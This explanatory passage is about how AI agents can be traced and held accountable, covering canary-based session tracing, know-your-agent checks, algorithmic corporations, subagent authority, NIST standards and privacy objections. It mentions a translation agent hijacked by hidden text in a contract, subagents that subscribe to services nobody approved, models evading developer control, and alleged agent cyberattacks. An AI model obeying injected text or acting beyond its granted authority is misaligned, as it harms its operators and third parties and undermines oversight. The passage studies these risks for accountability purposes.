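If the operator isn't trying to hide, the canary can be an unusual reference number in a support message. In tests, such canaries identified the right session almost every time. A dishonest operator could rewrite incoming text to remove odd strings, so Chocron and colleagues also use features that can't be removed without making the agent worse at its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call.

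Each feature may be common on its own, so the search should combine several. Suppose each appears independently in one of every 20 sessions. Four would appear together by chance in one of every 160,000 sessions, so a search of a million sessions would return about six false matches. With six features, only about one in 64 such searches would return a false match.

The method does not work on operators who run models on their own computers, and it requires an honest vendor. The agent must also still be active and reading material that investigators can influence, so the method can't trace an agent that has shut down. A match identifies an account but doesn't show who gave the order. If hidden text in a contract hijacked the translation agent, the search would lead to the translation company, which could then help investigators find the contract's source.

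### Know-your-agent checks

It is easier to trace an agent if it identifies its operator beforehand. "Know your agent" checks apply banks' customer checks to software. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, recommends that a service ask three questions before it carries out an important request:

- Does a valid signature show who operates the agent?
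- Did the person it represents allow this exact action, and is the permission still in force?
- Is the action within the service's own limits, or does it need fresh confirmation from the person?

The service then sends the person a receipt, so they can challenge an action they didn't want. A hijacked agent could pass the first two checks, but the third could still limit the damage.

Some agents will not identify themselves. An agent that works through its user's browser may look exactly like the user, because the service sees the same login and device. Loosemore therefore recommends limits on the action itself, which work whether a person or software makes the request. A reputation system for agents can't help when the service doesn't know that a request came from an agent.

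### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues would go further by creating the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. The owners would have to disclose their ownership. An A-corp could own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued.

A managing agent holds the A-corp's master key and gives subagents limited permissions. One might be allowed to spend up to $100, and another only to read network settings. A public registry lists the keys and can list the permissions, so a seller can check both before accepting an order. The law would treat everything done with a valid key as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not avoid liability by blaming a subagent that exceeded its instructions.

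Arbel and colleagues expect the threat of losing the A-corp's assets to make managing agents careful about which agents they trust. Managing agents should give broad permissions only to agents that share their goals, and A-corps that choose badly will run out of money. A badly run A-corp could still harm many people before it fails.

The A-corp's assets limit how much the penalty can deter. An A-corp with $1,000 that steals $5,000 and moves the proceeds elsewhere has only $1,000 left to lose. Arbel and colleagues' proposal would normally protect owners from liability beyond what they invested, though courts could hold them personally liable if they underfunded the A-corp or used it for fraud. A minimum capital requirement would work like a stake and impose the same cost on honest operators.

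They also argue that voluntary registration won't be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with its operator, and some businesses would prefer not to know who their customers are. They therefore propose eventually requiring agents to register and businesses to check that they have, perhaps starting with fields such as finance and healthcare. Reputation systems wouldn't help the pedestrian either, since ratings help only people who can choose which agents they deal with.

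### Agents that create agents

Authority is harder to establish when agents create other agents. Suppose a company's translation agent creates a helper to look up legal terms, and the helper creates another agent that subscribes to an expensive database. Each agent may have a valid key even though nobody at the company approved the subscription.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible or whether that person validly granted the authority. They propose registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified person or company. Software would check an agent's actions against legal terms while the agent works. Their definition of an agent includes copies and agents created by other agents.

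Under Arbel and colleagues' plan, by contrast, the helpers would have no legal identity of their own and would act only for the A-corp. Either way, helpers should face the same limits as copies. A helper should have no more authority than its parent, and its penalties should count against the company's record. Cancelling the parent's authority should also cancel the helper's.

Blycha and colleagues list testing their design in practice as an open question. They also acknowledge that some participants will stay outside any such framework, so registered agents will still meet unregistered ones.

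### Standards and binding rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how organisations should identify agents and control what they can do. It published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), on 5 February and accepted comments until 2 April. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, which have shaped plans for a demonstration project.

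NIST has since published guidance in stages. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. The most recent addition to the identity series is Booth's 27 October post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

This work mainly helps organisations manage agents they already know about. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Shaping the future of AI security* that the project does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions might. Buyers need a reputation system most for those outside agents. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that government agencies had no unified system for identifying AI agents either, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital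 IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

NIST's guidance does not require private companies to register their agents. Existing binding rules mostly concern the companies behind the software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case that Air Canada lost after arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also cite the European Union's product liability rules, which take into account a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale.

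California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk that a system will evade their control. Arbel and colleagues object that it doesn't specify how to attribute an evasion when a system has millions of instances or creates subagents. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case may help clarify which precautions the law requires of a developer, but a victim of an unknown agent would still have to find out whom to sue.

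### Objections and replies

Traceability threatens privacy, because a permanent record of an agent's dealings can reveal its user's business. Arbel and colleagues reply that a seller only needs to see the A-corp's credential, not its owner's name. They compare this to a card payment, in which the shop checks the card and the bank knows the customer. Chocron and colleagues' method likewise doesn't require agents to always disclose their operators.

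These safeguards hide the name, but others can still link an agent's activity. If a law firm's purchasing agent uses one credential everywhere, translators could compare its requests and guess that a client is planning a Portuguese takeover. Separate credentials for each marketplace would prevent this but make misconduct harder to trace. Tracing through logs also reduces privacy, since vendors must store customers' requests and search them without telling the customers. Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors accept only authorised search requests, limit their number and keep a record for auditors.

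Whoever issues credentials could also gain too much power. An issuer that can revoke an operator's only credential can shut that operator out of every market that requires one, and might use this power against competitors or critics. It would help if the issuer only confirmed who runs an agent and each marketplace decided whether to admit it. Operators should also get reasons for a revocation and a chance to appeal.

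Competition among issuers would reduce any one issuer's power, but dishonest operators would look for the least careful one. Buyers would then have to decide which issuers to trust, much as they now do with reviewers. Arbel and colleagues compare their registry to the certificates that browsers use to check websites, with a state or another designated authority as the final source of trust. Blycha and colleagues list how to govern such a registry as an open question.

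Newcomers are likely to lose work if buyers demand long records. An agent without a record needs closer supervision, but a buyer can start it on small, reversible tasks and check every result. Checking 300 translations at $40 each would cost $12,000, ten times the $1,200 that the translator would earn at $4 each, so most buyers would rather hire an established agent and let someone else test the newcomer. A marketplace could spread the cost by testing new agents on a shared set of contracts, then limit them to small orders while they build a record with real customers.

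Malicious negative ratings become more damaging when they affect supervision as well as sales. If three bad ratings trigger a full review of the next 50 jobs, an attacker could buy three translations for $12 and cause $2,000 of checks. The attack would be less worthwhile if the buyer first checked five extra jobs, for $200, and did more only if it found errors. The buyer's own findings should count for more than strangers' ratings. For tracing, a complaint should start an investigation but never settle who is responsible.

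An operator with a bad record can also hide behind an intermediary. It might hire a reputable agent to place its orders, or set up a company with no history. The hired agent's good record may be genuine, and the operator may not have told it what the orders are for. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in a long chain of delegation, each agent may pass on any request that breaks no explicit rule, even if the request would look suspicious in context.

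Holding the intermediary responsible for what it passes on gives it a reason to check its customers. Under Arbel and colleagues' plan, an A-corp is liable for everything done with its credential, and businesses that fail to check an agent's credentials could share the liability. A request could also carry a signed record of each party that passed it on, so a seller could refuse any request whose record omits a party. But strict liability would lead cautious intermediaries to turn away anyone they don't know, including honest newcomers.

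Resellers of model access create the same problem for tracing. If a scammer's agent reaches its model through a reseller, the vendor's logs show only the reseller's account. Investigators then need the reseller's logs, which it may not keep. They may not know who runs the reseller either, since most of the unofficial resellers that Zhang and colleagues found were anonymous. A vendor could require resellers to identify themselves and keep logs as a condition of access, but it would first have to recognise which of its customers are resellers.
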